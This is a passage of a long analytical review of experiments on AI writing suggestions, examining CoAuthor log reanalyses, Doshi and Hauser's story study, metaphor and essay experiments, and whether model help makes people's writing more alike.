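equality = 1 − |*H* − *M*| / (*H* + *M*)

A session with nine runs of typing and three accepted suggestions scores 1 − 6/12, or 0.5. A session with equal numbers of each scores 1, and one whose text came entirely from the writer or entirely from the AI scores 0. The stories averaged about 0.30, which means between five and six runs of typing for each accepted suggestion.

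A run of typing ends whenever the writer deletes something or moves the cursor, so someone who keeps stopping to fix typos will have more runs, and appear to share the work less, than someone who types the same words without mistakes.

The second measure, mutuality, is the proportion of a writer's actions that involve the suggestions:

mutuality = actions on suggestions / (actions on suggestions + actions alone)

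Actions on suggestions include asking for them, moving through the list and choosing one. Actions writers take alone include typing and deleting. The paper's printed formula lists typing, instead of asking for suggestions, among the actions on suggestions. This is probably a mistake, because it would give 0.5 to someone who only typed, but Lee and colleagues say that a writer who never interacts with GPT-3 should get 0. The stories averaged about 0.48.

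Equality and mutuality scores depended far more on the writer than on the prompt. One person averaged about 0.45 for equality and 0.75 for mutuality, while another stayed below 0.1 and 0.2. More random suggestions did not change the average scores for stories, but some people worked more closely with the unpredictable model and others with the predictable one. Lee and colleagues suspect that this is because writers wanted different things from the suggestions. In their survey, 63% used suggestions to advance the plot and 51% to add detail, and a surprising sentence is more useful for advancing the plot than for adding detail.

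These differences matter for any claim about how suggestions affect writers in general. If the model makes stories more alike, most of the effect could come from the heaviest users, while people like the second writer write much as they would without it.

### Why a higher vocabulary score says little about variety

In CoAuthor, sentences that contained both the writer's and GPT-3's words were more varied, by one measure, than sentences by either alone. Lee and colleagues scored each sentence by counting the different pairs of neighbouring words in it and dividing by the number of words. Across stories and essays together, the mixed sentences averaged 0.923, compared with 0.884 for sentences by writers alone and 0.876 for sentences by GPT-3 alone. They say the suggestions may have encouraged writers to use a more diverse vocabulary.

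The CoAuthor figure measures repetition within a sentence, so it doesn't measure homogenisation, which is repetition between different people's texts. In an invented example, a writer accepts the suggestion "The pig built a little hut next door" and adds "and painted it bright blue." The full sentence has 13 words and 12 different word pairs, so it scores 12/13, or 0.923, the same as the average mixed sentence. If a hundred writers accepted that suggestion and finished it the same way, each sentence would still score 0.923, although all hundred would be identical. Pooled together, they would have 12 different pairs in 1,300 words, a score of 0.009.

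The score also rises with sentence length. A sentence of *n* words with no repeated pairs scores (*n* − 1)/*n*, which is 0.8 for five words and 0.95 for twenty. A writer who adds to a suggestion makes it longer, so mixed sentences may score higher because they have more words. Even if nobody repeated a pair, the gap between 0.884 and 0.923 would appear if sentences by writers alone had about nine words and mixed ones about thirteen. Lee and colleagues don't report sentence lengths, so the result may have nothing to do with vocabulary.

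### Typing, editing and the feeling of ownership

After each session, writers rated their agreement with the statement "I feel like the story/essay is mine." Writers who had typed more of the final text themselves tended to give higher ratings, with a correlation of 0.3 for both stories and essays. The share typed therefore accounts for only about 9% of the variation in ratings, and feelings of ownership varied widely among writers who typed similar shares. Satisfaction with the text hardly correlated with the share typed (0.1 for stories and 0.0 for essays).

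The amount of editing made even less difference to ownership, with a correlation of 0.1 for both kinds of writing. People may still come to own a machine's sentence by reworking it, because the measure was too crude to rule that out. Lee and colleagues counted every deletion and cursor movement anywhere in the text, so correcting a typo in one's own sentence counted the same as rewriting a suggestion.

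The correlation of 0.3 may not mean that typing more makes writers feel more ownership. Caring about a prompt may lead a writer both to type more and to feel more attached to the result. Part of the correlation may also come from people who habitually type a lot and give high ratings.

### Four patterns over time

Averages over a whole session don't show when the writer turned to the model. Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Ink and Algorithm*, split all 1,445 CoAuthor sessions into one-minute windows and measured four things in each, including the number of requests and the share of characters from GPT-3. They then compared sessions with dynamic time warping, which stretches or shrinks one sequence to match another, so a person who relies on the model for the first three minutes of a short session can match someone who does so for the first eight minutes of a long one. Grouping similar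 sessions gave four patterns, shown here for stories and essays together. The last column gives writers' average agreement, from 1 to 7, with the statement that they would have written something better alone.

| Pattern | Requests | Requests accepted | Accepted suggestions changed | Characters from GPT-3 | Better alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More requests in the second half | 10.1 | 62% | 46% | 20% | 3.0 |
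| Steady use throughout | 18.3 | 66% | 17% | 35% | 3.6 |
| Few requests, tailing off | 7.9 | 65% | 36% | 18% | 3.0 |
| Heavy use early, then mostly alone | 14.9 | 77% | 34% | 36% | 2.7 |

The third pattern was the most common, with 550 sessions. The second and fourth groups had the same proportion of machine text in the end but used it differently. People who got help early and then wrote mostly alone were the most positive about the system. Steady users changed the fewest suggestions, were the most inclined to think they would have done better alone, and were the least satisfied with the result. These are modest tendencies, because ratings within each group vary by nearly two points in either direction.

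Yang and colleagues describe the third group as trusting the AI little and the second as trusting it a lot. The acceptance rates don't support this very well, since the two groups accepted suggestions for 65% and 66% of their requests. The third group asked less often, but a writer may ask less because the story is going well.

In a second reanalysis by members of the same group, *Modifying AI, Enhancing Essays*, Yang, Raković and colleagues (2024) estimated how accepting suggestions unchanged or revising them affects the text, again using stories as well as essays. One outcome was the average length of a main clause together with its subordinate clauses, which they treat as a sign of complex syntax. They estimate that revising an above-average share of accepted suggestions makes these units 0.96 words longer and that leaving an above-average share unchanged makes them 0.87 words shorter.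 Revision was also associated with more advanced vocabulary and slightly more cohesive text.

Writers either revise an accepted suggestion or leave it unchanged, so the gain from revising and the loss from not revising are nearly the same finding. Part of the effect is also mechanical, because adding a clause to a suggestion makes the sentence longer, and longer clauses don't necessarily make better fiction.

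The larger problem is that Yang and colleagues call their estimates effects, although their statistical method adjusts for things such as the topic and GPT-3's settings but not for who the writer was. Skilled writers may revise more and also write more complex sentences, with or without GPT-3. The estimates barely changed in checks such as adding a random variable to the analysis, but these checks cannot detect an unrecorded cause. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they lacked information about the writers. They also report separate effects for non-native speakers of English, although by Lee and colleagues' count there was only one among the 63 writers.

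### Suggestions that nobody can use as they are

If reworking suggestions matters, a designer could try to make writers do more of it. *Ai.llude* (Zhou and Sterman, 2024) gave 27 creative writers, mostly students, an editor with two kinds of suggestion from GPT-3.5 Turbo. One was an ordinary fluent continuation, and the other combined four unrelated fragments: a plot event, a detail of the setting, a harmless background incident and a jokey continuation. Writers had to alter the second kind to make it fit. They wrote for about an hour, and the suggestions stayed locked for the first 15 minutes or until the writer had written 150 words, so that writers would start with their own ideas.

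The stories averaged 1,205 words, of which 31% came from the model, though the model's contribution ranged from none to 2,197 words across writers. Writers kept 60% of the words in fluent suggestions and 16% in fragmented ones. They also made nearly twice as many edits to fragmented suggestions, and more of them said they felt a need to rewrite these.

Zhou and Sterman conclude that imperfect suggestions increase rewriting. Their measures support this, but they count deletions as edits, and much of the increase is probably deletion. A writer who keeps one of the four fragments word for word and deletes the other three has kept about 25% of the suggestion without rewriting any of it. The writers' comments suggest that both rewriting and deletion happened. One described the fragments as a "launch pad" for sentences entirely in their own words, and another complained that one or two of the four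 were usable and the rest was generic.

Counting the words writers kept would mostly miss some of the most interesting uses. Two writers said that even suggestions they deleted had helped them think. Another, writing about an AI character, treated the stray ellipses between fragments as that character's voice, then worked the program's error message into the story.

It remains unclear whether the fragments made people feel more ownership. Each writer used both kinds in one story and rated the whole story once, so the ratings can't separate their effects. Across the 27 stories, ownership correlated at 0.2 with the share of text the writer typed and at 0.1 with the number of edits, close to Lee and colleagues' results. With so few people, a correlation of 0.2 is compatible with a true value from about −0.2 to 0.5, and Zhou and Sterman say that neither study settles the question. They also excluded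 people who only pressed the suggestion button and wrote nothing, who would have been the most informative cases at the low end.

### What is missing without an unassisted group

Logs are very good evidence of what writers do with suggestions. They can also support firm conclusions about the suggestions themselves if the researcher assigns the settings at random, as Roemmele and Gordon did with temperature. But everyone in CoAuthor and Ai.llude wrote with a model, so neither study can show whether the suggestions made the stories more alike. The 73% of each CoAuthor story that the writer typed may also differ from what that person would have typed without the model.

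Comparing heavy and light users within the logs is a poor way to measure the effect of suggestions. Lee and colleagues found that the number of accepted suggestions correlated more strongly with text length (0.48) than writing time did (0.29), and took this as a hint that suggestions could make writers more productive. However, accepted suggestions are part of the text, so accepting more of them automatically makes it longer. Comparing sessions by the same writer removes differences between people, but a writer may ask for more help on days when she is stuck.

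The choices within a session also affect one another, because each accepted sentence becomes part of the text that the next suggestions continue. *Causal Inference for Human-Language Model Collaboration* (2024) therefore treats CoAuthor sessions as chains of decisions and estimates their effect on the formality of the finished text. This is more realistic than treating each choice separately, but the estimate still depends on having recorded whatever influenced both the writer's choices and the result.

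CoAuthor's story prompts come from a public forum where people post their own stories in reply. Those people chose their prompts and had no ten-minute minimum or $2.50 fee, so any difference in similarity between their stories and CoAuthor's could come from the setting. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* argues that CoAuthor leaves open how to measure how much AI shapes a finished text, and uses a controlled experiment instead. Padmakumar and He had already run one in the CoAuthor editor.

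## Experiments in which writers read machine text and then write their own

When two writers insert the same suggested sentence, their stories are alike partly because both contain the model's words. To test whether a model also changes what people write themselves, researchers can show them machine text, stop them from pasting it, and see what they write next. If the stories still become more alike, the writers must have picked up something besides the wording, such as a plot or a way of interpreting the task.

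### Five examples for three words

In Roemmele's experiment, 23 people each got five sets of three words and wrote a sentence around each set, first alone and then with five machine-written examples in view. They had to keep the words in the given order and make a reader curious about the story behind the sentence. They could not reuse the examples, which came from a small GPT-2 model that Roemmele had trained further on 10,000 stories. To train it, she deleted most of the words in each sentence and had the model rebuild the sentence from the rest.

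Some of the borrowing is easy to see. One writer, given "shoulders", "waves" and "color", first described diving through the waves with aching shoulders. After reading examples, one of which mentioned cropped hair with waves of the same colour, the writer described shoulder-length hair with bright pink waves. Another writer, given "spent", "wind" and "him", first described a tired runner on a beach. After reading about a woman in the saddle who kept the wind from blowing through her hair, this writer described a woman by the water with the wind whipping her hair.

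Sixteen readers then chose the sentences whose stories they most wanted to read. Roemmele had used a language model beforehand to score how probable each word set was as a sequence. She used only the most probable tenth, which she called easy, and the least probable tenth, which she called hard. One easy set was "his, body, relax", which is almost a sentence already, and one hard set was "peculiar, rob, more".

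| Share of readers' choices | Written before the examples | Written after the examples | Machine's own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy word sets | 0.384 | 0.354 | 0.262 |
| Hard word sets | 0.329 | 0.375 | 0.296 |
| All word sets | 0.356 | 0.365 | 0.279 |

The examples seem to have helped only with the hard sets, where the later sentences won 41 more votes than the earlier ones out of 896. With the easy sets they won 26 fewer out of 848, which could be chance. Over all 1,744 votes, they won 15 more. Each sentence took part in eight votes, so half a dozen unusually good sentences could account for the gain of 41.

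To check that the examples were responsible, Roemmele measured how similar in meaning each human sentence was to the closest of the five examples. The average similarity was 0.921 for sentences written before people saw the examples and 0.923 for those written afterwards. Among the later sentences, those that readers preferred scored 0.925 and the others 0.922. She concluded that writers had taken content from the examples and that this made their sentences more appealing.

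Writers probably took content from the examples, but it is much less clear that this is why readers liked the hard-set sentences more, because everyone had already practised before seeing the examples. Practice alone might also have brought people's sentences closer to examples they had never seen, though Roemmele argues that it would not. Someone who has already used the obvious interpretation of three words has to find another, and the five examples, which she had filtered to differ from one another, offered several that a new sentence could resemble. The sentences for easy sets also moved towards the examples about as much as those for hard sets, but did not become more appealing. She suggests that people were already good at the easy sets and had less to gain. Practice would produce the same pattern, since a harder task leaves more room to improve.

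Writers also read some machine text in the first round. After each set in both rounds, the program showed them short stories that GPT-2 had continued from their own sentences, as a reward for interesting writing. Everyone had read some of GPT-2's prose by the second set, so the difference between the rounds would be smaller than the full effect of reading machine text.

### A plot idea for an eight-sentence story

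Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, avoided the problem of order by randomly assigning people to write with or without machine text. They asked 293 people in the UK to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults about an adventure on the open seas, in the jungle or on a different planet. 95 wrote alone, 100 could ask GPT-4 for one story idea, and 98 could ask for up to five. Each idea was a three-sentence summary of a story on the writer's topic. Every request used the same prompt, which writers couldn't change, and the page blocked copying and pasting. Writers could still retype an idea, but they had to expand its three sentences to eight.

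About 88% of the people who could ask for an idea did so, and those allowed five asked for 2.55 on average. The analysis includes everyone in each group, even those who asked for no ideas. This keeps the groups comparable, because people who decline help may be a different kind of writer, but it makes the measured effect of the ideas slightly smaller.

Another 600 people then rated six stories each on nine-point scales, without knowing that AI was involved. The novelty score averages ratings of how novel, original and rare a story is. The usefulness score averages ratings of how well the story suits its audience, how feasible it would be to develop into a book, and how likely a publisher would be to do so.

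| | No AI idea | One idea | Up to five ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty (1 to 9) | 3.85 | 4.06 | 4.16 |
| Usefulness (1 to 9) | 5.02 | 5.21 | 5.48 |
| Enjoyment (1 to 9) | 4.51 | 4.73 | 4.89 |
| Similarity to the rest of the group (0 to 100) | 89.96 | 90.83 | 90.68 |

Stories written with access to up to five AI ideas were rated 8.1% more novel and 9.0% more useful. Readers also found them better written, less boring and more likely to have a twist, though no funnier. These gains are reliable but small. Access to AI explains less than 1% of the variation in the ratings, and even the best group's average novelty rating was below the middle of the scale. Writers' ratings of their own stories didn't differ between groups, but with about 95 writers in each, a gain of the size that readers saw would have been hard to detect.

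The stories give some idea of what the ratings mean. In one of the least novel unassisted stories, someone puts on a coat, rows to an island and starts to fish. In a story written with access to one idea, and rated near the middle for novelty, a crew crosses the Indian Ocean in search of an ancient treasure, survives storms and pirates, decodes cryptic symbols and discovers the true meaning of friendship. This is more of a story than the fishing trip, but it is also the kind that many other people might be given.

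### Larger gains for less creative writers

Before writing, everyone took the Divergent Association Task, which asks for ten words that are as different from each other as possible and scores them by how far apart their embeddings are. Among people with low scores, access to five ideas raised the novelty of their stories by 10.7% and usefulness by 11.5%, and readers rated the stories as up to 26.6% better written. Access made little difference for people with high scores. With five ideas, the two groups wrote about equally good stories.

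For novelty, this levelling appeared only with five ideas. With one idea, writers benefited nearly equally, whatever their score. Doshi and Hauser also estimated these figures by fitting a straight line through all the writers, so the largest gains describe the far end of the line, where there are few people. The scores come from a task of naming ten unrelated words, which is a different skill from telling a story. I trust the general pattern, that weaker writers gained more, but not the exact percentages.

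### How much more alike the stories became

To measure similarity, Doshi and Hauser averaged the embeddings of the other stories in a writer's group, computed the cosine similarity between that average and the writer's story, and multiplied by 100. A story with a high score is typical of its group. Access to one idea raised the average score by 0.871 points, and access to five raised it by 0.718.

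Both increases in similarity were less than one point out of 100. Among unassisted writers, the most and least typical stories were only 8.10 points apart, so the increases amount to 10.7% and 8.9% of that range. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (Wan and Kalman, 2025) reports that similarity scores rose by 10.7% and 8.9%, but the scores rose by about 1%.

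The range is a poor yardstick, because it depends on only two stories and tends to grow as more people take part. The standard deviation, which measures how widely scores typically spread around their average, is better. It can be worked out from the paper's standard error:

0.161 × √95 ≈ 1.6 points

The increases are therefore about half a standard deviation, which is a moderate effect. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average story written with access to AI ideas was more typical of its group than roughly 70% of unassisted stories were of theirs. A reader with a handful of stories from each group would probably not notice the difference.

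Ordinary standard errors are about right for these scores, whereas for average pairwise similarity they are too small because the pairs overlap. The average of a group points in the direction that best fits its stories overall. Replacing one story turns that direction slightly, but because it was already the best fit, the other stories' scores hardly change on average. The increases are 3.8 and 3.0 times their standard errors.

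To find where the extra similarity came from, Doshi and Hauser also compared each story with an AI idea on the same topic. This was the first idea the writer had received or, for writers who had received none, one picked at random from those given to others. Stories by unassisted writers had an average similarity score of 82.85, and stories by people who had used an idea averaged 87.59. *Generative artificial intelligence enhances creativity but reduces the diversity of novel content* (Doshi and Hauser, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, reports unassisted scores spanning 17.67 points, so the difference was about a quarter of that range. The 23 people who could have asked for an idea but didn't averaged 82.89, almost the same as unassisted writers, which suggests that few people in the unassisted group were secretly using AI.

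The likely explanation is that each writer moved towards the idea they were given, and that ideas on the same topic resembled one another. An experiment by Li and colleagues gives a reason to expect that resemblance. Stories that only AI agents had worked on had an average diversity of 0.19, compared with 0.53 for stories that only people had worked on.

### What readers thought the writer had earned

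After rating the stories, Doshi and Hauser's readers learned whether each writer had used AI and read any ideas the writer had received. They then rated how far the story reflected the author's own ideas and how strong the author's ownership claim was. The combined score was 7.74 out of 9 for unassisted stories, 25% lower for writers with access to one idea, and 31% lower for those with access to five.

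Readers also divided the imaginary profits from each AI-assisted story between the writer and the creators of the AI tool. On average they gave the writer 61% when one idea had been available and about 59% when five had, a difference that could be due to chance. The remaining 40% or so went to the tool's creators, although the tool had supplied only a summary or two and writers could not paste its text. Readers who thought the writer owned more of the story gave the writer more of the money, about 7.7 percentage points for each extra point of ownership.

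The 40% probably overstates how strongly people feel. Readers had to give a number between 0 and 100, with only two possible recipients named, which may draw people towards an even split. They were also not asked what share a friend should get for suggesting the same plot. Separately, 52% of readers agreed that the people whose work the AI's output was based on should be compensated, and 32% disagreed. Most (59%) accepted using AI for an initial idea, but 70% objected to having it write a whole story without disclosing it.

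### Supplying the idea or supplying the explanation

In Doshi and Hauser's experiment, the model supplied only plots, so the results don't show whether help at a later stage would make stories more alike. Dong and Yakura (2026), in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, compared help at both stages, using metaphors instead of stories. They registered the experiment publicly in advance and recruited 644 writers, 318 native English speakers and 326 with another first language. Each writer completed the sentences "It feels like ___. This is because ___." for four experiences, such as living in the messiest room they had ever had.

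One group wrote alone. In the AI ideation group, GPT-4o offered five complete answers, each with a metaphor and an explanation, before people wrote anything. In the AI refinement group, people had to write their own metaphor first, and GPT-4o then offered five explanations for it. Writers in both AI groups could copy a suggestion word for word, so this experiment, unlike the others, does not separate influence from copying.

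Dong and Yakura scored each metaphor by its similarity to the average of the other metaphors written about the same experience in the same group. A higher score means the metaphors were more alike.

| Average similarity | Alone | AI ideation | AI refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 0.421 | 0.457 | 0.426 |
| Non-native speakers | 0.398 | 0.451 | 0.409 |

AI ideation reduced the collective diversity of metaphors for both kinds of writer. AI refinement had no detectable effect on diversity compared with writing alone, and metaphors were clearly more varied with AI refinement than with AI ideation. Dong and Yakura conclude that people should come up with the ideas and leave the polishing to AI.

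However, the design nearly guaranteed the refinement result. The similarity score covers only the metaphor, which people in the refinement group had finished before GPT-4o offered anything. When Dong and Yakura scored the metaphor and the explanation together, refinement made the answers more alike by 0.046 and ideation by 0.028, and the difference between the two could be chance. A better summary is that the model made whichever part of the answer it supplied more similar across writers. That still supports having people supply the ideas to keep ideas varied, but it doesn't show that AI polishing is harmless.

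The appendix's example instructions for non-native speakers in the refinement group tell GPT-4o to suggest metaphors as well as explanations, which is what the ideation group was supposed to get. This may be a printing mistake, but if the researchers used these instructions, the refinement results for non-native speakers don't test refinement.

Non-native speakers produced more varied metaphors than native speakers when both wrote alone. With AI ideation the gap shrank from 0.024 to 0.006. A change that large could easily be chance (p = 0.28), so the gap may have narrowed, but Dong and Yakura's claim that the advantage was erased is too strong. Of the non-native speakers in the AI groups, 37% chose to work with GPT-4o in their own language and translate at the end, and their metaphors were the most varied. Because they were not assigned to this method, they may have differed from the rest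 in other ways.

An independent group of 351 people rated the answers from 0 to 100. With AI ideation, native speakers' metaphors scored 4.8 points higher for novelty and surprise, while non-native speakers' scored only 0.8 higher, which could be chance. Both groups gained 3 to 4 points for how fitting the metaphor was and how well the explanation worked. The novelty gain was largest among the weakest answers. For native speakers it was 7.5 points near the bottom of the range and 4.5 near the top, and for non-native speakers it appeared only near the bottom. Doshi and Hauser also found larger gains for less creative writers, but in this experiment a weak writer could simply submit one of GPT-4o's metaphors.

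### Giving writers different ideas

If stories become more alike because everyone gets similar ideas, giving writers more varied ideas should prevent it. Wan and Kalman first used Doshi and Hauser's prompt to get 30 ideas for an adventure on another planet, which had an average similarity of 91.0. They then had GPT-4o write 300 plots as ten invented people, such as Carlos, a technophile from the Caribbean who loves comedy. Plots by different characters had an average similarity of 82.9.

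Wan and Kalman gave these plots to writers in a smaller version of the same experiment, with 97 stories. The stories were no more alike with AI ideas than without. On the original experiment's measure, similarity fell by 0.49 points with one idea and by 0.36 with up to five, but both falls could be due to chance. A separate analysis of pairs of stories found a reliable fall for one idea, but a more cautious version of that analysis did not (p = 0.06). Wan and Kalman acknowledge that the experiment was too small and estimate that it would need about 165 people.

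The experiment is small, but its ranges of plausible values exclude the increases that Doshi and Hauser found. The range for one idea runs from a fall of about 1.4 points to a rise of about 0.5. The range for up to five ideas runs from a fall of 1.3 to a rise of 0.6, which only just excludes the earlier increase. The bigger weakness is that no group received the old, uniform ideas, so the comparison is between two experiments with different models and different writers, and either difference might matter. Nobody rated the stories either, so we don't know whether varied ideas improve stories as much as the uniform ones did.

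In one part of *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026), Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues gave people ideas from a model and had them write stories of three to five sentences around three given words, such as "stamp", "letter" and "send". Stories written with ideas from a single model were slightly less varied than unassisted ones. Using five models and many invented characters gave more variety than using a single model in most of the forms of human-AI collaboration they tested. They also had people propose scientific hypotheses, and these were more varied than unassisted ones even when the ideas came from a single model.

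Reading AI ideas can also increase variety in other kinds of task. *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (2024) describes a large experiment in which people thought of new uses for an everyday object after seeing example ideas. People who saw many AI ideas were no more creative on average, but their ideas as a group were more varied. The examples mixed AI ideas with human ones, so the AI may have added a second source of ideas, whereas GPT-4 was the only source in Doshi and Hauser's experiment.

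### Is this a social dilemma?

Doshi and Hauser say that their results resemble a social dilemma, such as overfishing, in which each person does better by choosing something but everyone ends up worse off if they all choose it. Writers who use AI get better ratings, but if they all use it, their stories become more alike and readers have less to choose from. Dong and Yakura describe a similar conflict, in which the group that gained the most in ratings produced the narrowest set of metaphors.

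The experiments support the first half of this argument fairly well, at least for average writers, but they don't establish the second half. In a social dilemma, the loss from everybody using AI has to exceed the gain. Doshi and Hauser measured the gain in rating points and the loss in similarity points, and their data can't be used to convert one into the other. Readers might happily accept stories that are half a standard deviation more typical if they are also 9% more useful.

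One could test this by giving some readers only stories written with AI ideas and others only stories written without them, then asking which readers enjoyed their set more and wanted to read on. In the experiment, each reader saw six stories drawn at random from all the groups, so it did not show how readers respond when every story is written with AI ideas. The novelty ratings may also depend on that mixture. A treasure hunt story might seem fairly fresh next to one about a fishing trip, but rather stale after five other treasure hunts. If so, each writer's gain from using AI would shrink as more people used it, and writers would have less reason to keep using it.

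The gain in ratings also doesn't seem to depend on the loss of variety. Access to five ideas improved the ratings more than access to one, especially for usefulness, but the stories were no more alike. If Wan and Kalman are right, varied ideas might remove most of the loss. Writers then wouldn't have to choose between better stories and more varied ones, and the problem would be how companies set up their assistants, which a single company could fix.

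The argument also assumes that more AI use always means less variety. Nguyen and colleagues give a formula that shows when this is true. Suppose a share *x* of writers use AI. If we pick two stories at random, both will be unassisted with probability (1 − *x*)², both will be AI-assisted with probability *x*², and there will be one of each with probability 2*x*(1 − *x*). The average difference between two stories is then

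*D*(*x*) = (1 − *x*)² *D*(unassisted pairs) + *x*² *D*(assisted pairs) + 2*x*(1 − *x*) *D*(mixed pairs)

Suppose that two unassisted stories differ by 0.50 on average and two assisted ones by 0.46. If an assisted and an unassisted story also differ by 0.50, diversity (the average difference across all pairs) is 0.49 when half of the writers use AI and 0.46 when they all do, so the first half to adopt it cause only a quarter of the loss. If such mixed pairs differ by 0.52 instead, diversity rises to 0.505 when a quarter of the writers use AI, returns to 0.50 at half, and then falls below it. It rises at first because the early users' stories differ more from the unassisted stories than those differ from each other.

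Doshi and Hauser don't report the mixed pairs, which determine whether real stories behave like the first case or the second. Nguyen and colleagues found examples of both. Diversity generally fell as more people used a single model, but it was sometimes highest when only some people used the varied mixture of models and characters.

Finally, writers may use AI for reasons other than better ratings. In Doshi and Hauser's experiment, nobody was paid for quality and the most creative writers gained little, yet almost nine in ten of the writers who could ask for an AI idea did. People who thought poorly of their own stories were no more likely to have asked. In a small study by Nguyen and colleagues, 50 people could choose whether to get AI ideas for their scientific hypotheses, and 67% accepted. The group's hypotheses were 5% more varied than those of people working without AI, but readers scored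 them 5% lower for quality.

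## Experiments in which writers can insert suggested text

Writers in Doshi and Hauser's experiment could not paste the model's text, but most writing software lets people insert a suggested sentence with a key press. Experiments that allow insertion have to separate any similarity caused by the inserted words from any caused by changes in what people typed themselves. The best of these experiments tested essays, opinion posts and other short non-fiction, not stories.

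### Word suggestions and picture captions

Phone keyboards suggested single words long before language models could write usable sentences. Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos (2020), in *Predictive Text Encourages Predictable Writing*, had 109 people each write captions for twelve photographs on a touchscreen. Everyone used three keyboards in turn. One always showed the three most likely next words, as predicted by a small language model trained on captions. Another showed no suggestions, and the third showed them only when the model gave its top prediction a high enough probability.

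To compare captions typed with and without suggestions, the researchers checked every finished caption against the same model. They counted a word as predictable if it would have been among the model's three suggestions before the writer typed its first letter, whether or not the writer had seen any suggestions. Captions typed without suggestions averaged 14.6 words, of which 6.7 were unpredictable. With suggestions always visible, captions averaged 13.9 words, of which 5.6 were unpredictable. The suggestions therefore reduced the number of unpredictable words by about one per caption.

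Arnold and colleagues think this happened in two ways. Sometimes people used a suggested word in place of a more specific one, such as "man" for "hitter". Sometimes they skipped a word: someone about to type "green tennis court" sees "tennis" on the keyboard, taps it and never types "green". Of the captions typed without suggestions, 69% had at least one place where a suggestion would have offered a shortcut like this. Captions typed with suggestions also had slightly fewer adjectives. The researchers thought of these checks after seeing the main results, so the findings are tentative. But people were not just saving effort, because the longest captions came from the keyboard that required the most typing.

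The experiment measured how close captions were to the model's predictions. If different people's captions move towards the same predictions, they will usually become more alike, but Arnold and colleagues did not test this. In a dissertation, Arnold (2020) reports that suggesting whole phrases made writing even more predictable than suggesting single words did.

### Three hundred essays and two models

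Padmakumar and He tested longer suggestions and directly measured how similar different writers' essays were. They had 38 freelance writers produce 300 argumentative essays of around 300 words, on ten questions such as whether it is selfish to pursue risky sports. The writers wrote 100 essays alone, 100 with the base model GPT-3 and 100 with InstructGPT, which OpenAI had tuned on human feedback. Both models suggested continuations in the CoAuthor editor.

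The writers used the two models about equally. For each essay, they asked for suggestions about nine times, accepted one about 70% of the time, and took roughly a third of the final text from the model. Any difference between the two assisted groups is therefore unlikely to come from how much help the writers took.

| | Alone | Base GPT-3 | Feedback-tuned InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of essays' key points (Rouge-L) | 0.1536 | 0.1578 | 0.1660 |
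| Five-word phrases that are unique | 99.1% | 98.8% | 97.7% |
| Key points that are unique (strictest rule) | 98.2% | 97.1% | 95.0% |
| Key points that are unique (loosest rule) | 54.3% | 51.4% | 49.4% |

Essays written with InstructGPT were the most alike on every measure, but the effect on similarity was small. A score of 0.1536 means that two 100-word lists of key points share about 15 words in the same order, and 0.1660 means they share about 17. The drop in unique key points is better evidence because it passed the permutation test, which overlapping pairs don't distort.

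Padmakumar and He found no statistically significant effect of GPT-3 and concluded that writing with it does not increase homogenisation. But every figure in the table shifted in the same direction with GPT-3 as with InstructGPT, by a fifth to three fifths as much. The experiment may have been too small to detect an effect of that size.

InstructGPT's effect is easiest to see in the repeated phrases. In the unassisted essays, no five-word phrase appeared more than seven times. In the InstructGPT essays, "keep up with the news" appeared 14 times, "on animal welfare when humans" 12 times and "selfish to pursue risky sports" 11 times. Nine of the ten most common phrases are fragments of four longer ones, and they mostly repeat the question the writers were answering. Restating the question at the start makes an essay a little dull but hardly narrows the range of opinions, so the loss of unique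 key points is more worrying.

InstructGPT probably made the essays more alike because its suggestions were more alike. The five continuations it gave for a single request had an average Rouge-L of 0.20, against 0.11 for GPT-3. Writers took about a third of their text from the model, so when two essays are compared, only about a tenth of the comparisons are between machine text and machine text (0.32 × 0.32). If writers had taken two thirds, nearly half would be. This rough calculation suggests that homogenisation could grow faster than the model's share of the text.

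These models are old. OpenAI built the tuned model, text-davinci-003, on a later base model than the version of GPT-3 in the experiment, so tuning may not explain the whole difference between them. Writers in 2026 are far more likely to use a tuned assistant than a base model, so the InstructGPT column is the better guide to current tools.

### Whether the writers' own words changed

Padmakumar and He used the keystroke log to separate the text each person typed from the text the model supplied. They counted five-word phrases in each part, leaving out any that mixed the two. The phrases people typed repeated about as often in all three conditions, but those from InstructGPT repeated much more. The researchers then did the same for key points. Points they attributed to InstructGPT were more alike than points they attributed to GPT-3, but the points people contributed were about equally alike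 whichever model they used.

Padmakumar and He conclude that a model's help did not affect people's word choice or arguments. They call this relatively optimistic because it would limit the risk that people and models gradually make each other more uniform, but they add that people might change with repeated use. The evidence that help had no effect is fairly good for word choice but much weaker for arguments.

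Matching five-word phrases is a poor way to detect borrowed ideas. Two writers can reject the same suggestion and still take up its topic without sharing a phrase, as Ana and Ben did with the hut.

The analysis of key points comes closer to measuring ideas, but it has no unassisted group. It compares what people contributed when writing with GPT-3 and with InstructGPT, so if reading either model's suggestions pushed people towards the same arguments, the comparison would not show it. Padmakumar and He reasonably left out the unassisted essays, because the points people contribute to a co-written essay are only part of its list and aren't comparable with the full list from an essay written alone.

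Any analysis of the typed text has another problem. If writers accept the model's sentences for the obvious points and type only the more personal ones, their own text will look more varied than it would have otherwise. This could hide a real influence on what they chose to say.

### Reading a suggestion before having an idea

*Reactive Writers* describes how that influence might work. Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues interviewed 19 people immediately after they had written an opinion post, not a story, about whether social media is good for society. After a pause of about two seconds, the editor showed unrequested suggestions from a GPT-3 model that the researchers had instructed to argue for one side. During the interview, the researchers replayed each writing session and asked what the person had been thinking at particular moments.

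In traditional theories of writing, writers search their memory for something to say and then put it into words. The interviews suggest that automatic suggestions can reverse this order. A writer pauses to think, a sentence appears, and they stop thinking to read it and consider whether they agree. If they do, they often accept it, then look for a personal experience that fits. One participant said, "Well, now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence."

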